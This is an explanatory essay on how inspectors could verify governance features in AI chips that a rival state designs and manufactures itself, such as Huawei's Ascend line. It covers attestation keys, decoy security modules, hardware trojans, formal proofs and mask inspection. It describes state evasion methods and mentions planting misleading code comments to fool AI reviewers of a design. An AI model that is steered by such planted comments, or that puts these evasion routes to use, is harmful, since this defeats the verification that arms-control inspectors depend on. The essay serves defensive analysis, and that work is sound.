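# Verifying governance features in AI chips that the inspected state makes itself

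## Why it matters who makes the chip

An AI chip is a processor designed to do the huge numbers of multiplications and additions behind modern AI in parallel. The best known are the graphics processing units (GPUs) made by the American company Nvidia. The Chinese company Huawei sells a competing line called Ascend. Developers of the most capable models link tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips in data centres, which makes the chips an obvious thing to regulate. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, point out that anyone can copy data or an algorithm and send it around the world, whereas a piece of hardware can only be in one place at a time.

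Suppose two rival states agree to limit AI computing, for instance by capping the computation used to train a single model. Each will want proof that the other is complying. Governance features, which are functions inside an AI chip that report or limit its use, could provide part of that proof. The inspected state is the state whose chips are being checked, and the term includes its chip designers, factories and data centre operators. The inspecting state is the state that wants assurance, and it either sends its own inspectors or relies on those of an agreed international body.

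If the inspecting state trusts the company that built the chip, it can largely take that company's word that a feature is present and works. But China designs its Ascend chips itself and increasingly manufactures them too. An American inspector can't rely on the maker's word for these chips, because the inspected state builds and controls them. The inspector has to find out whether the features are present, whether they work as declared, and whether anything else in the chip undoes them.

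### What the features would do

Most proposals come down to some mix of four functions.

- Signed usage records would log what a chip has run, such as the number of operations that went into training a model, with a digital signature that exposes any later edit.
- Firmware checks would confirm that the chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, is an approved version.
- Location reports would have the chip answer timed queries from servers at known places. No signal outruns light, so a quick answer limits how far away the chip can be.
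- Licences would let the chip run certain workloads, or run at full capacity, only while it holds a signed permission that has not expired.

O'Gara and colleagues also discuss limiting how many chips can connect to one another, which would keep a cluster too small for a large training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, programmable processor. That processor could enforce whatever rules the parties agree on, including limits on training computation.

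All of these depend on the security module, the small part of a chip that holds its secret keys, checks its firmware and signs its reports. At start-up the module computes a hash *h* of the firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single bit. The inspectors send a fresh random number *r*, so that nobody can replay an old answer. The module signs *h* and *r* with the chip's private key *k* and returns the signature *s* = Sign(*k*; *h*, *r*). This signed statement is called an attestation. The inspectors check *s* with the matching public key and compare *h* with the hash of the approved firmware.

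A successful check shows only that something holding *k* signed the approved fingerprint. It does not show that *k* exists only inside that chip, that the module computed *h* from the firmware actually running, or that the module controls the rest of the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) identifies the private key as the main security problem for location reports, because anyone who extracts it can make the chip appear to be somewhere else. If the manufacturer is honest, extracting the key requires a difficult physical attack on a finished chip, but a dishonest manufacturer could keep a copy of the key.

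Chips also differ in how much of a security module they have. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed security specialists for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the US research organisation RAND. The specialists often favoured a region of the chip used only for security, because a small, simple circuit is easier to protect. Nvidia's AI chips lack such a region and instead handle security on a processor that also has other functions.

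### From code to working chip

Engineers start with the hardware description, code that specifies what the chip's circuits do. Software converts that code into a netlist, the list of logic gates and the connections between them. Other software then places the gates and routes the wires. It works mostly with standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each perform one logic function and recur all over the chip. The result is the layout, a geometric drawing of every layer.

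A mask shop then turns the layout into masks, which are patterned plates. The factory uses them to print the chip's layers one after another onto a wafer, a silicon disc that carries many copies of the chip. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers. The factory cuts the wafer into dies, one chip each, and a packaging plant mounts one or more dies together with stacks of memory and seals them into the part that a customer receives. Near the end of this process, somebody loads the firmware and puts secret keys into the security module. The chip then goes to a data centre, where the operator has physical custody of it for years.

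Whoever controls a step can change what comes out of it, and the later steps will copy that change. The table compares who controls each step for an Nvidia chip and an Ascend chip, both in use in a Chinese data centre.

| Step | Nvidia chip from TSMC | Huawei Ascend chip |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware description | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Netlist and layout | Nvidia, following TSMC's design rules | Huawei, following its foundry's design rules |
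| Masks | TSMC | Chinese firms |
| Wafers and dies | TSMC | Chinese foundries, chiefly SMIC |
| Package and memory | TSMC and partners, with South Korean or American memory | Chinese firms, with Huawei-designed memory from the Ascend 950 onwards |
| Keys and firmware | Nvidia | Huawei |
| Operation | Chinese data centre | Chinese data centre |

TSMC is the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, and SMIC is China's largest contract chipmaker. Some earlier Ascend chips contained dies from TSMC, so the right-hand column describes current production better than it describes the full stock of chips already in Chinese data centres. If American inspectors were checking Nvidia chips, the inspected state would control only the last row. They would worry about tampering in the data centre, and they could ask Nvidia what an untouched chip looks like. With the Ascend chip, no row includes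 a friendly party they could ask.

The same difficulty applies to American chips as to Chinese ones. An agreement between the two countries would presumably have each inspect the other, and a Chinese inspector has no particular reason to believe what Nvidia says about its own design.

### When designer, factory and operator cooperate

A threat model describes who might attack a system and what they can do. Baker and colleagues note that threat models in hardware security research often, though not always, treat the manufacturer or the assembly and test company as the untrusted party. Companies that design chips mostly have them made abroad, and they worry that someone will insert a hardware trojan, a deliberate hidden change to the circuits, during production.

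Verification is far easier when the chip's designer is honest. Engineers can compare the finished chip with the designer's correct layout, or with a reference chip that the designer has certified as good. They can treat a match as reassuring and any difference as a warning.

When a state makes its own chips, inspectors have to assume that the designer, the factory, the packager and the data centre operator may all be working together, with a government behind them. Scher and Thiergart likewise assume that well-resourced states will attempt evasion. Inspectors can still compare chips with a reference chip and with the design, but a match no longer shows that the chips are free of backdoors (hidden ways to switch off, bypass or falsify a governance feature, whether in hardware, firmware or keys). If the designer put a backdoor in the hardware description, the layout, the masks, every die and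 the reference chip will all contain it, and so they will all match.

Independent records lose value in the same way. An auditor is normally reassured when the design files, the factory's logs and the packager's shipping lists match, because a forger would have had to corrupt three organisations to make them agree. If all three answer to one authority, that authority can make the records match. The operator makes verification harder still, because it has years of private access to the chips and some say in which ones an inspector sees.

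A cheating state can choose a scheme that needs few accomplices, so inspectors cannot count on the conspiracy being large, even if the industry is. A change at the design stage might take a handful of engineers, and the factory would then print it on every wafer without anybody there knowing. The team that copies the private keys at the end of the line could also be very small. The concern may be overstated for a conspiracy across all four industries, which would need many people to keep quiet. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers and staff interviews among the ways to catch a violation, but how well these work depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

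Inspectors also have to account for ordinary mistakes, because security features regularly fail even at companies that are trying to make them work. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who in 2020 used a laptop to break an Intel security module with a high official certification. They also cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered during 2024 in its own and its competitor AMD's confidential computing and related hardware. A designer who wanted to cheat might only need to leave a plausible bug in place and remember where it is. A bug can allow prohibited computing whether or not anyone intended it, but intent matters a lot politically, because the inspecting state would have found something that looks like a violation and could be an accident.

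### From trusted suppliers to an untrusted designer

Much of the writing on governance features was developed for a supply chain controlled by the United States and its allies. O'Gara and colleagues, whose work came out of an August 2024 workshop, argue that hardware is a promising way to govern AI partly because a few companies dominate its production: Nvidia in design, TSMC in manufacturing, and ASML and others in chipmaking equipment, most of them in countries allied with the United States. Scher and Thiergart add that export controls help by concentrating AI computing in fewer countries, which reduces the number of governments that need to join an agreement. These arguments rest on the dominance of Nvidia chips, and they weaken as Huawei sells more of its Ascend chips.

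In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) drew on half a century of nuclear inspections to ask what inspectors would need to establish. His hypothetical treaty requires states to declare their advanced AI chips and ensure that the chips always have certain design features, including a unique identifier. Inspectors check that not many advanced chips are in use at undeclared locations, and that "not many" of the chips at declared locations lack the required features. For his cost estimates, Baker assumed that a serious violation would take between 10,000 and 100,000 chips running for a year.

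Inspectors can examine a random sample of chips instead of proving that every chip in a country is perfect. A violation large enough to matter involves enough chips that a reasonably large sample will probably include at least one of them.

In Baker's inspections of declared chips, inspectors name a random selection of identifiers, the operator produces those chips, and the inspectors check them for tampering. To do this, they need to know what an unaltered chip should contain. A footnote raises the possibility of inspecting the chipmaking machines to verify that they introduce the required features from the start, which Baker expects to be harder, more disruptive and more sensitive. Random sampling addresses rare violations, but a backdoor in the design is in every chip. Even a sample of one contains it, and the inspectors may examine that chip without recognizing the backdoor.

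Petrie and colleagues recognised that their scheme depends on the supply chain. They want the added processor's design to be open source and its manufacture to be secured and monitored "to the satisfaction of all relevant parties". The main problem is how to do this in practice when one of those parties owns the factory.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues listed what an untrusted chip designer adds to the inspectors' work. Someone has to generate the secret keys without letting the designer keep copies, and has to stop the designer from abusing its usual authority to approve firmware updates. The inspectors must verify the claimed design as well as check that the chip matches it. They need trustworthy fingerprints of the approved firmware, since the designer would otherwise supply the values they compare against. They also cannot accept the published performance figures, because a chip that secretly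 runs twice as fast as its specification would let a data centre do twice the computing that its declared number of chips allows.

They think these difficulties "may be resolvable". But they warn that without a major effort, which could extend to replacing millions of insecure chips, features inside AI chips will probably have unfixable flaws that allow circumvention. Both judgements rest on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the team's own analysis. This is a reasonable basis for identifying the problems, but a much weaker one for concluding that the solutions will work against a state.

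### What inspectors have to confirm

Put together, the untrusted designer and the need to cover a whole fleet of chips leave inspectors with four claims to confirm.

1. The design is sound. It contains the agreed features, they do what the inspected state declares, and nothing in the design gets around them.
2. The silicon matches the design. The circuits in a finished chip are the ones in the design that the inspectors reviewed, with nothing added, removed or altered on the way.
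3. Every chip is like those examined. Or, in Baker's more forgiving version, not many are different.
4. The keys and firmware are under agreed control. No one outside the chip holds its private key, and no one can install firmware that the parties have not approved.

To check the claim about the design, reviewers have to find the security module and examine how it connects to the rest of the chip. Baker and colleagues warn that the module could be a decoy, flawless in itself and able to pass every review, but with no real control over the parts of the chip that do the computing. Checking the connections means seeing much of the design that the inspected state would rather keep secret. The claim also has to cover the performance specification, because a limit on operations depends on counting them accurately.

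Confirming that the silicon matches the design requires physical examination, and the best-established methods destroy the chip. An inspector who takes a chip apart and finds it correct has excellent evidence about that chip, but needs some other basis for extending the finding to the chips still running. That basis has to come from choosing the sample at random, watching production, or running less destructive tests on many more chips.

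Control of keys and firmware is a different kind of problem, because inspecting a chip's circuits can't reveal whether someone has copied its private key. The state could keep a copy on a government server and use it to sign valid attestations that misreport what the chip is doing. Firmware raises a related problem, because the state can change it after an inspector has approved the chip.

A failure in any one of the four undoes the others. Suppose inspectors review the design thoroughly, image fifty chips and find no discrepancy, and establish by good sampling that the fleet is uniform. If the designer kept the keys, the inspectors still know nothing about what the data centre is doing, even though the chips are sound. If the keys are held securely but the inspectors missed one bypass in the design, the chips will sign plausible reports about computing that the security module does not monitor.

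All four concern chips that the inspected state has declared, so none would reveal a secret factory or an undeclared data centre. Baker treats finding those as a separate goal with its own methods, including satellites, short-notice inspections and monitoring of purchases. Monitoring devices attached outside the chip can reduce reliance on the chip's own features, but they detect less of what happens inside it.

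### The Ascend line

The market research firm IDC put Nvidia at 34% of China's market for data centre AI chips in the first half of 2026 and Huawei at 28%, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia shipped 678,000 of these chips in China over those six months, 44% fewer than a year before, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). If IDC's percentages refer to units, Huawei shipped about 560,000.

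Huawei ranks itself higher than IDC does. Its executive Eric Xu said at the end of September that Ascend had overtaken Nvidia in Chinese sales (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), although Huawei conceded in its press release that figures on Nvidia's share are hard to gather. IDC and Huawei may be covering different periods or counting different things. IDC's ranking is safer for the first half of the year because IDC has less of a stake in the result. Either way, inspectors who could verify only Nvidia chips would miss a very large part of the new supply.

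Leading Chinese developers such as DeepSeek still train their models largely on Nvidia hardware and then use more domestic chips to run them, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). But DeepSeek also plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at one data centre in Inner Mongolia. That site would have more chips than the upper end of Baker's range for a serious violation, which Baker chose in 2023, when chips were slower.

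At its annual conference in Shanghai on September 17, 2026, Huawei announced that the Ascend 960DT is due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 970 and 980 series should follow in 2028 and 2029, according to ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026). Caijing's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026) reports that Huawei has moved up the 960DT by three quarters and the 960PR by one quarter, and that it intends to keep releasing one generation a year.

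At this pace, inspectors who need more than a year to review a design will always be approving a chip that Huawei has already replaced. An inspection plan based on the old timetable for the 960DT would have just lost nine months. The accelerator also works alongside other chips. Huawei has developed 11 chips around UnifiedBus, its technology for linking processors, for connections, storage and management as well as computing. Baker and colleagues note that their doubts about AI chips apply equally to the other high-performance chips in the same cluster, so a review of only the Ascend die would miss parts that might help someone evade the rules.

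Huawei has admitted that it cannot supply enough chips to meet demand, according to Peddie (2026) in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*. The Straits Times reported that Huawei had raised the price of the 950DT by 60%, citing tight supplies of components. The shortage makes each chip that inspectors destroy more expensive and gives Huawei a reason to resist any step that slows production.

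Huawei has already shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to over 370 customers. Each supernode joins many AI chips so that they work as one computer. Caijing describes the thousand-plus already deployed as using the older 910C chip. Those machines can receive new firmware, but nobody can add a missing circuit to a finished chip. Baker and colleagues give a sense of what large-scale replacement might cost, with four million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each coming to $120 billion.

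It is harder to establish which security features Ascend chips have today than how many of the chips there are. Baker and colleagues list Huawei, Nvidia, Google and the British chip designer Graphcore among the companies that have implemented or announced plans for a form of confidential computing, and for Huawei they cite a 2024 paper by Dhar and colleagues. Confidential computing isolates a program inside the hardware so that whoever runs the server cannot read the data or alter the program, and an attestation lets the customer confirm this remotely. It includes secure boot, which means the chip will not start with firmware that lacks a valid signature. Together these provide the components a governance feature needs, which are a private key, a measurement of the firmware and a signed report.

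But "implemented or announced plans" includes features that may not exist yet, and a published design is not evidence that a particular Ascend model on sale contains it. Confidential computing also has a different purpose from inspection. It protects a customer who distrusts the data centre but trusts the chip's maker, while inspectors would have to distrust both. Baker and colleagues expect the current versions from Nvidia, Google and Huawei to be hackable.

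## Reviewing the chip's design for missing features and backdoors

Inspectors who trust neither the data centre nor the chip's maker have to begin with the design, because a backdoor there ends up in every chip. They have no trusted version to compare it with. *Third-Party Hardware IP Assurance against Trojans through Supervised Learning and Post-processing* (Gaikwad, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) points out that the designer also decides what counts as normal speed and power use. So the inspectors have to work out from the design alone whether it does what the inspected state declares and nothing else.

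### What the inspected state hands over

Reviewers need the hardware description, the netlist, the layout and the standard cell library, which gives the logic function and internal drawing of every cell. The description is the easiest of these to read, but the factory works from the layout, so a description reviewed on its own might have little to do with the chip. Reviewers would also want a specification and a list of every operating mode, including those meant only for factory testing.

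The inspected state could disclose the whole chip, or only the security module and its connections to the rest of the chip. Full disclosure lets reviewers look for a bypass anywhere, but it exposes the most valuable work of a company like Huawei and gives reviewers far more material than they can examine closely. Baker and colleagues suggest that exposing this work may do less harm than expected, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading AI chip technology.

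A small disclosure is much easier to review. *Security Verification of Low-Trust Architectures* (2023) describes a design that confines all trust to one small enclave, which greatly reduces the amount of hardware to be verified. But that enclave only has to protect what is inside it, while a governance module has to control the very large computing arrays outside it. Disclosing "the module and its connections" therefore has to include every route by which instructions, data, clock signals and firmware reach those arrays, and every route by which results leave. This is considerably more than the module alone, but much less than the details of how the arrays do arithmetic. Methods that let reviewers examine a design without taking away its secrets could make this wider disclosure easier to accept.

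### Checking that the module is in charge

To rule out a decoy module, reviewers can start at the arrays that do the multiplications and trace the wires backwards to find every signal that can start an operation. Every route from those signals to the arrays should pass through a gate that the security module controls, so deleting those gates from the netlist (the map of the chip's connections) should leave no route. A program can run this check on a very large netlist because it only has to follow the wires, not work out the values they carry.

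The map shows that a gate exists, but the gate could still open without the module's permission. Reviewers therefore write rules for how the chip must behave, such as "no array starts an operation unless the permission signal is on" and "every finished operation reaches the usage counter". For attestation, the rules must require the processor to run the same firmware that the module hashed, with no chance to swap it in between.

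### Proving that a counter counts

A small usage counter shows why reviewers want proofs as well as tests. Let *c* be the current count. At each tick of the clock, *d* is 1 if the chip has just finished a batch of operations and 0 if it has not, and *n* is the number of operations in the batch. The counter should obey

*c*(next) = *c* + *d* × *n*

A 64-bit word of data, *x*, also passes through this part of the chip and should not affect the count. But suppose the design contains a hidden exception that makes the counter skip an update when *x* has one particular value.

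Trying all 2^64 possible values of *x* (about 18 billion billion) would take about 585 years at a billion tests per second. A full day of random testing at that speed would have about a 1 in 200,000 chance of hitting the right value, so this counter would almost certainly pass ordinary testing.

In formal verification, a program called a solver treats *x*, *c*, *d* and *n* as unknowns, as in algebra, and searches for any combination that breaks the rule. If the exception exists, the solver returns the value of *x* that triggers it. If the counter is sound, the solver proves that no combination breaks the rule, which covers all 2^64 values at once. For a circuit this small, the solver takes well under a second.

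Larger circuits are harder to check because their behaviour depends on what happened earlier. A solver can start from reset and check every possible input for, say, a thousand clock ticks. The result, called a bounded proof, doesn't cover later ticks. At a billion ticks per second, a thousand ticks last one millionth of a second, so the proof would miss a backdoor that activates only after that.

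A full proof uses induction. The solver shows that the rule holds at reset, and then that if it holds at one tick it also holds at the next. But the solver considers every state the circuit's registers could represent, including states the chip can never reach. Suppose the counter pauses in a factory test mode, and blowing a fuse before sale permanently disables this mode. The solver may report that the counter fails when the fuse is blown and test mode is on. A sound design can never enter that state, but someone has to prove separately that test mode is off whenever the fuse is blown. Engineers call such extra facts helper assertions, and an experienced team can spend months finding them for a complex design.

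AI has recently made this much faster. In *From Bounded to Unbounded RTL Proofs via Agentic Construction of Helper Assertions*, Ding, Bai and colleagues (2026) from UCLA and Nvidia had AI agents write the helper assertions while a commercial proof engine checked them. They collected 587 hard properties from 13 families of designs, including memory hubs from industrial GPUs. Their system proved 80.5% on average across the families, against 36.4% for the best alternative. It also proved all 104 properties of one production design with 68,400 lines of code. The engine checked those 104 properties in a median of 7.3 minutes with the helper assertions, but had no answer after 12 hours without them.

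Inspectors can use an AI agent's suggestions without trusting the agent, because if it suggests a false helper assertion, the proof engine rejects it and the proof fails. Inspectors still have to trust the engine, and two rival states might each insist on running their own.

The inspected state could also do the laborious part of the review itself. *Unlocking Hardware Security Assurance* (2023) describes proof-carrying hardware, in which an outside supplier delivers a circuit together with formal proofs of its security properties. Inspectors would re-run the proofs and carefully read the assumptions behind them. A proof that the counter works "provided test mode is off" gives no assurance if the operator can turn test mode on.

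### Following secrets and looking for hidden modes

The rules for a private key are different because they concern where the key could end up. Information-flow tracking labels the key and passes the label to everything the key influences. If a labelled signal reaches an output it shouldn't, reviewers have found a leak. The strict version compares two imaginary runs of the chip that are identical except for the key. An observer outside the module should see no difference between them except in the signatures, which are supposed to depend on the key. The same method also works in reverse, to check that the operator can influence the usage counter only by running real work.

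Even a modest component can need many security rules. *AKER* (2021) expanded 18 templates into 316 security properties, 164 of them about information flow, for a circuit that controls which parts of a chip may access which others. It checked them by simulation, which covers only the cases that somebody runs. *Information Flow Coverage Metrics for Hardware Security Verification* (2023) also used simulation, to follow a built-in key through OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. Formal proofs about information flow are harder than proofs about a counter because they compare pairs of runs. To make these proofs manageable, *SLED-IFV* (2026) uses a language model to choose how to split a large proof into pieces, but only the formal tool can accept the result.

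Reviewers also look for modes that the inspected state has not declared. They can list every register, fuse and command that changes how the security module behaves, and compare that list with the one the state declared. A hidden exception like the one in the counter stays idle during normal use, so reviewers can also flag wires that never changed during extensive tests, or that affect the output for only a tiny share of inputs.

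Legitimate security circuits can look just as odd. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from OpenTitan's boot code, which checks some values twice and stores "true" and "false" as 0x739 and 0x1d4 instead of 1 and 0. This stops an attacker from defeating a check by flipping a single bit, but it looks pointless. A reviewer who doesn't know the reason might report the double check as suspicious, or fail to notice where one is missing.

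### Matching the description to the layout

The work of reviewing the description is wasted if the factory receives a different design, so reviewers also have to show that the description, netlist and layout are equivalent.

An equivalence checker pairs each register in the description with its counterpart in the netlist and proves that both compute the same next value from the same inputs. The counter's rule is a single line in the description and several hundred gates in the netlist, but the checker can show that they always give the same result. Another program identifies the cells in the layout, traces the metal between them, and compares the recovered circuit with the netlist. Reviewers also have to check the cell library, since a cell labelled as an AND gate might contain something else. They need to check each type of cell only once, however many times the chip uses it.

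Chip companies routinely run both comparisons to catch their own errors. An adversarial review must be stricter about what the comparisons leave out. Engineers usually add test circuitry after producing the netlist and run the equivalence check with that circuitry switched off. The check therefore doesn't cover how the chip behaves with the test circuitry switched on, which is another reason to prove that the test mode stays off. Baker and colleagues add that the layout must contain no analog additions, which are parts that act through voltages or timing and have no counterpart in the digital netlist.

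A simpler idea is to run the description through the design tools again and see whether the same layout comes out. Baker and colleagues point out that the tools take shortcuts to save time and can give different results from one run to the next, so a mismatch may not indicate a problem. They add that rerunning the tools takes a lot of computing power, citing Amazon's figure of 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores working in parallel on a single modern design. An equivalence proof avoids the mismatch problem because it compares what two circuits do, which can be the same even when their gates are arranged quite differently.

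Equivalence checking could also help with Huawei's yearly releases. If reviewers can prove that a block is unchanged from the last generation, they can spend their time on the new blocks. They would still have to compare the approved layout with real silicon, and Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to a hardware description as an unsolved research problem.

### Automated searches for trojans and bugs

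Formal proofs only test the rules that somebody has written. Machine learning can be used to search for trojans without specifying in advance exactly what they do, and some published scores are excellent. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanLoC*, trained classifiers on a language model's internal representation of design code. The classifiers reached an F1 score of 0.99 on 4,407 test modules. F1 combines the share of trojans found with the share of alarms that are correct, and a perfect score is 1. GPT-4o was right 94% of the time when simply asked whether a module contained a trojan.

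Those numbers are weak evidence of how well the classifier would detect a state's best trojans. Another language model, GPT-4.1, wrote the trojans, and the modules average only about 110 lines. Each clean circuit also came in four altered versions. If versions of one circuit ended up in both the training and the test data, the classifier's task was easier than an inspector's would be.

*Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a detector can miss far more trojan gates in circuits that were absent from its training data. The study used 16 netlists from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known trojans. One standard method found 85% of the trojan gates when the training data included gates from the same circuits, but 39% when the training data excluded every version of the circuit under test.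 Five families of circuits are too few to give a reliable general rate, but the score fell for all five. A new Ascend chip would also be unfamiliar to the detector.

False alarms become unmanageable on large designs. Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou (2026), in *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection*, found 69% of the trojan gates in a test set of 11,392 gates, with 4.74 false alarms per 1,000 gates. At that rate, a block of a million gates would produce about 4,700 false alarms, and somebody would have to investigate each one.

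In a 2025 contest run by the design software company Cadence, teams searched 60 hidden netlists for ten known types of trojan. *Demystifying Gate-Level Localization of RTL Trojans* (Nader Tehrani, Davoodi and Topaloglu, 2026) reports that the top five teams recognised only 70% of the clean netlists as clean. The paper's own method, which uses hand-written rules, correctly identified 19 of the 20 clean netlists, located the trojan gates more accurately than the top teams did, and processed all 60 netlists in under a minute. But the rules describe those ten published types, and a state would presumably use a different one.

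Gaikwad and colleagues partly address the problem of unfamiliar circuits by inserting many known trojans into the suspect design itself and training a classifier on the result, so that it learns what is normal for that design. This assumes that the real trojan is too small to distort the training. Further processing cut false alarms by up to 92.85%, but the method still depends on the real trojan resembling the inserted ones.

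A state that wants deniability may prefer a plausible bug to a trojan, so tests of bug-finding are at least as relevant as tests of trojan detection. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SecRTL-Bench*, planted 413 security flaws in real open-source designs and asked nine current language models to identify, locate and repair them. Most of the flaws changed a single line. Gemini 4 Argon had the best overall score, 59.83 out of 100. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest detection rate, at 91%, but was very poor at locating the flawed lines. This weakness matters because an inspector who knows only that a design contains a flaw has little evidence to present to the inspected state.

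Writing down what a design must never do seems to help AI reviewers as well as proof engines, which is encouraging for a treaty. In these tests, when Peng and colleagues told the models that a flaw was present and also gave them the design's security requirements, the models' scores for locating it were on average 11.1 points higher than with the hint alone. Also telling the models the type of flaw gave almost no further benefit.

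MacDonald and colleagues tested AI agents on 34 real security bugs in the firmware of Caliptra, an open-source security module for data centre chips. Developers had fixed these bugs after the models' training data ended. The agents found 17 of them with Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five Flash scans of Caliptra's runtime firmware, which runs once start-up is complete, found 25 issues, 16 of which turned up in only one scan, so repeating a scan is worthwhile. A single scan of part of OpenTitan's hardware description cost about $146 and produced five findings, all of which the maintainers confirmed as previously unknown security bugs.

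None of these error rates come from flaws chosen to defeat the tool being tested. An inspected state could run every public tool on its own design and keep only a backdoor that none of them detects. It might also write comments in the code to mislead an AI reviewer. MacDonald and colleagues assume that the code contains no such tricks, which is reasonable for a friendly project but not here. Inspectors can at least remove the comments and keep some of their tools private. They can also scan an archived design again whenever better models appear, so a backdoor that evades the tools of 2026 would also have to evade those of 2028, when the chips would still be running.

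### Existing, open and joint designs

The two states could agree on a security module that both trust and require each chipmaker to build it into its chips, instead of having reviewers look for faults in a design that the inspected state made for its own purposes. Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare these approaches in *Part III* of a series on hardware guarantees.

Adapting an existing commercial module is quicker and cheaper than designing a new one. But companies design these modules under pressure to ship, to resist attackers less dangerous than a state, and often make them hard to separate from the rest of a proprietary chip. An open-source module avoids some of these problems. Anyone can examine it, including both governments, and reviewers can reuse most of their work from one chip generation to the next. The obvious candidates are OpenTitan, which is already used in Chromebooks, and Caliptra,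 which is already used in data centre chips.

Open designs still contain bugs. MacDonald and colleagues report 64 confirmed findings across Caliptra, OpenTitan and a related project, although some are the same bug found in separate scans. Maintainers can now fix these bugs, which is a point in favour of openness, but the findings also show how many bugs can survive in code that outsiders have been free to read for years. Bugs in the hardware description are the most serious, because no update can repair chips that already contain them.

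Even with an agreed module, reviewers would have to check Huawei's own connections between the module and the computing arrays, because a sound module with bad connections is a decoy. These connections differ from chip to chip, so reviewers would have to repeat the check each time.

China might also distrust a design that came largely from American companies. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency (NSA) deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They describe this as speculation, and the two cases turned out differently.

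DES, a cipher from the 1970s, scrambles data using fixed tables of numbers. Its designers did not explain how they had chosen the numbers, and critics suspected a backdoor. Around 1990, academic researchers published a powerful method of attack and found that the tables resisted it unusually well. The designers had known about the method all along and kept it secret. The tables made the cipher stronger, although its short key was a real weakness.

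Dual_EC_DRBG uses two published constants to generate random numbers. In 2007, researchers showed that whoever picked the constants could have picked them to make the output predictable. Nobody could tell from the constants alone whether this had happened. NIST, the American standards agency, told users in 2014 to move to other generators, after leaked documents strengthened the suspicion that it had.

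In both cases experts had the complete design but could not settle the matter by examining it, because they had no explanation for why the numbers were chosen. Aarne and Petrie therefore want a detailed justification for every design choice, so that a choice with no good explanation stands out. The designers could set a constant using a public recipe that leaves them no freedom, such as taking the digits of pi. If a constant has to be random, both states can contribute to it.

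A suspicious state may still insist on jointly designing a new module. This would make it harder for either side to slip something in, but it would take longer, and the new design would lack the testing that OpenTitan and Caliptra have had. Aarne and Petrie think that a processor's logic and firmware are particularly suitable for checking after the fact, while tamper-proof enclosures may need a new joint design. That seems right for the logic, because formal proofs now work well on circuits of this size. The most practical course is probably to start from an open module, have both states demand reasons for its design choices, and replace the parts that neither can justify.

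### Honest mistakes and missing rules

Asking the designer for reasons works less well on bugs. If reviewers find that a permission check is missing, the designer can say that somebody forgot it. This will usually be true, but a check left out on purpose would look the same.

Experts may not even agree on whether a fault matters. In MacDonald and colleagues' study, more than one Caliptra maintainer judged 56 of the AI's findings, and pairs of maintainers agreed only 51% of the time on whether a finding was a real security bug. One maintainer gave more weight than the others to whether an attacker could exploit the problem on its own. These maintainers knew the code and had no reason to mislead one another, so American and Chinese reviewers would have much more to argue about. An agreement could avoid some of these disputes by requiring a fix for any flaw that affects a governance feature,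 whatever its cause, and leaving intelligence agencies to judge whether it was deliberate.

The other gap is in the list of rules, because verification tools "are only as strong as the provided properties" (*Isadora*, 2021). Writing those properties takes a lot of manual work, part of which *Isadora* automates by deriving information-flow rules from the design itself. This is risky with an untrusted designer, because rules derived from a design with a backdoor may describe the backdoor as normal behaviour. AI has not removed the need for people here either. Experts wrote or reviewed all the properties in Ding and colleagues' tests, and *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) notes that one multi-agent system evaluated on OpenTitan still needs human-reviewed verification plans.

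The usage counter shows how easily a rule can fall short. The solver proved that the counter adds *n* whenever the chip finishes *n* operations. But if *c* is a 64-bit number, adding 1 to its largest value gives 0, which obeys the rule in 64-bit arithmetic. A chip that performs 10^15 operations per second, a realistic speed for an AI chip, would reach that value in about five hours and start again from zero. The proof would still be correct, but the counter would be useless for measuring a training run that lasts for months. A second rule, that the count must never go down, would expose the problem, but somebody would have to think of writing it.

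## Following the design through masks, wafers and packaging

An approved design is only a set of files. A mask shop, a factory and a packaging plant must each reproduce it faithfully to make a working Ascend chip, and the inspected state controls all three. If inspectors can follow the design through these steps, they will have better grounds for believing that the silicon matches it and will need to take apart fewer finished chips.

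### Why a mask does not look like the layout

A factory prints each layer by shining light through a mask, and a lens shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size on the wafer. SMIC's best machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm, millionths of a millimetre), but many of the features they print are much smaller than that. The light therefore blurs the pattern, which rounds off corners and shortens lines. Software compensates by distorting the mask, as *Optical Proximity Correction (OPC)* explains. For instance, it exaggerates a corner on the mask so that the corner prints sharply on the wafer. The software corrects the whole chip this way, using a model of the factory's exposure process.

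Even a mask that hasn't been tampered with therefore differs from the approved layout almost everywhere, and a small deliberate change could go unnoticed among the corrections. Inspectors need to compare the mask with a corrected layout they produce themselves, because the factory's version could already contain the change.

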